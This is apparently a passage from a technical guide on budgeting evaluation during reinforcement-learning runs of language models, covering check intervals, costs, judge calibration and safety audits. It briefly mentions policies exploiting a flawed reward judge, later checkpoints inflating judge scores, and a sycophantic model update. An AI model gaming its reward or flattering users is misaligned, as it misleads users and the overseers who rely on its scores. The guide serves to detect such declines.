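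The audit uses prompts sampled from ordinary use, and raters look for one clearly defined failure, such as dangerous medical advice. A model that fails once in 1,000 responses has about a 49% chance of failing at least once in 670, so requiring zero failures will block about half of such models. The team should decide beforehand whether it wants a rule that strict.

Expert testers can also block a release, even if the win rate and audit are good. OpenAI adopted a similar rule after its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

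### If a decline is five times likelier

If the chance of a decline is 10% per 100 steps instead of 2%, the best interval between checks falls to about 230 steps, and 13 checks cost about $51,000, bringing the whole plan to $66,400. A team may be able to anticipate this higher risk. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the step at which exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per step. Exploitation would therefore begin after about a fifth as many steps for a policy and judge with five times the usual exposure.

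The team should give up the second half of the run first. If a decline has a 10% chance of beginning in each 100 steps, it has a 96% chance of beginning before step 3,000 and an even chance of beginning before about step 700. Ending at step 1,500 cuts the number of checks to six and saves $150,000 in training costs. Part of that money could go towards a better reward model.

If the run has to last 3,000 steps on the original budget, the team can choose between five checks of 785 comparisons and 13 checks of 300, which cost about the same. The cost formula gives these totals for checks and wasted training:

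| Size of the decline | Five large checks, per 100 steps | Thirteen small checks, per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Five points | $4,540 | $5,110 |
| Ten points | $3,290 | $1,970 |

Small checks are therefore worthwhile only if the team expects steep declines. The formula overstates losses when a decline is this likely, because it counts new declines while an earlier one is still undetected. Correcting for this cuts the large checks' advantage for five-point declines to about $200 per 100 steps, but small checks remain much cheaper for ten-point declines. In either case, the team should keep the final comparison and the audit, which protect users.

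### If the team combines judge scores with human labels

Under the sampling rule from Angelopoulos and colleagues, 519 human labels and about 8,700 calibrated judge scores match the precision of a 785-comparison check for about $2,700. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for the lowest cost of reaching a variance of τ²:

(√(c_H·A) + √(c_L·D))² / τ²

Here c_H and c_L are the prices of a human label and a judge verdict, and A and D are the variances each contributes. For the judge in the running example, A is 0.16 and D is 0.09. The formula shows how quickly the saving disappears as the judge gets worse.

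| Judge's agreement with people | Cost of a check |
|---|---|
| 90% | $1,590 |
| 80% | $2,680 |
| 70% | $3,430 |
| 60% | $3,840 |
| No judge | $3,925 |

At 80% agreement, the best interval shortens to about 420 steps, and seven combined checks cost slightly less than the original five but would need about 61,000 prompts. With 2,000 prompts per check, the team needs 585 human labels and pays $2,945.

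Landesberg and Narayan offer a quick way to check such a split, which is to compare the human labels' share of the variance with their share of the cost. Here the labels account for 86% of the variance and 99% of the cost, so extra judged prompts would be a better use of money than more human labels, if the team could find more prompts. More elaborate sampling is probably unnecessary. Liu and colleagues tested an adaptive method on 19 question-answering systems, and it beat simple proportional sampling within bins of similar judge scores on only four.

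The saving depends on new human labels at every check. Fiedler shows that PPI++ can use another model's labels only if the weight on the judge's verdicts is the reciprocal of Youden's J. In the running example, the weight would rise from 0.6 to 1.67, which magnifies the judge's errors. Even then, the estimate is unbiased only if the judge's error rates haven't changed.

### If only $5,000 is available

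The team should spend most of it on one comparison between the chosen checkpoint and the model in use.

| Question | What $5,000 can establish | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do people prefer the new model? | An 80% chance of detecting a 55% win rate | $3,925 |
| Is a serious failure common? | A clean audit of 155 responses rules out rates above about 1.9% | $775 |
| Did the responses change suddenly during training? | 1,000 judge comparisons per checkpoint would show it, unless the change fools the judge | $300 |
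| When did quality peak? | Nothing reliable | – |
| Which of two similar checkpoints is better? | Nothing reliable | – |

Spreading the 785 human comparisons over all 30 checkpoints would give each about 26, with a margin of error of ±19 points. *What Broke & Why* describes a checkpoint that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500. With so little money, the team has to choose the checkpoint using the automated judge's scores. If several checkpoints have similar scores, the team should take the earliest, because training tends to inflate the scores of later checkpoints.

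*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this approach, reserving human evaluation for the final choice because it is too slow and expensive to use during training. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) followed it in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. A frozen copy of the starting model graded research plans during training. Experts then spent 225 hours on the final evaluation and preferred the trained model's plans to the starting model's for 70% of research goals. This is good evidence that training improved the model, but it can't show whether an earlier checkpoint would have done even better.

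The advice suits cheap runs. If 100 steps cost $1,000, the interval formula would give only one check before the end, at about step 1,600. In the expensive run above, following the advice would have meant spending another $52,000 on a policy that was getting worse, then choosing among checkpoints with a judge that favoured the later ones.

### How an outsider can assess an evaluation budget

- The team set the smallest difference that mattered, the number of ratings and the stopping rules before it saw any results.
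- People rated the released checkpoint on prompts that played no part in choosing it.
- At least some human checks followed a schedule, so the team could have found a decline that its judges missed.
- Judge scores come with confidence intervals, which Lee and colleagues found that reports usually omit, and with the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the model being tested.
- If the team corrected the judge's scores, it says which model's responses supplied the human labels.
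- A claim that testers found no serious failures includes the number of responses they examined.
- The team reports how many checkpoints it tested and any alarms it overruled, with its reasons.
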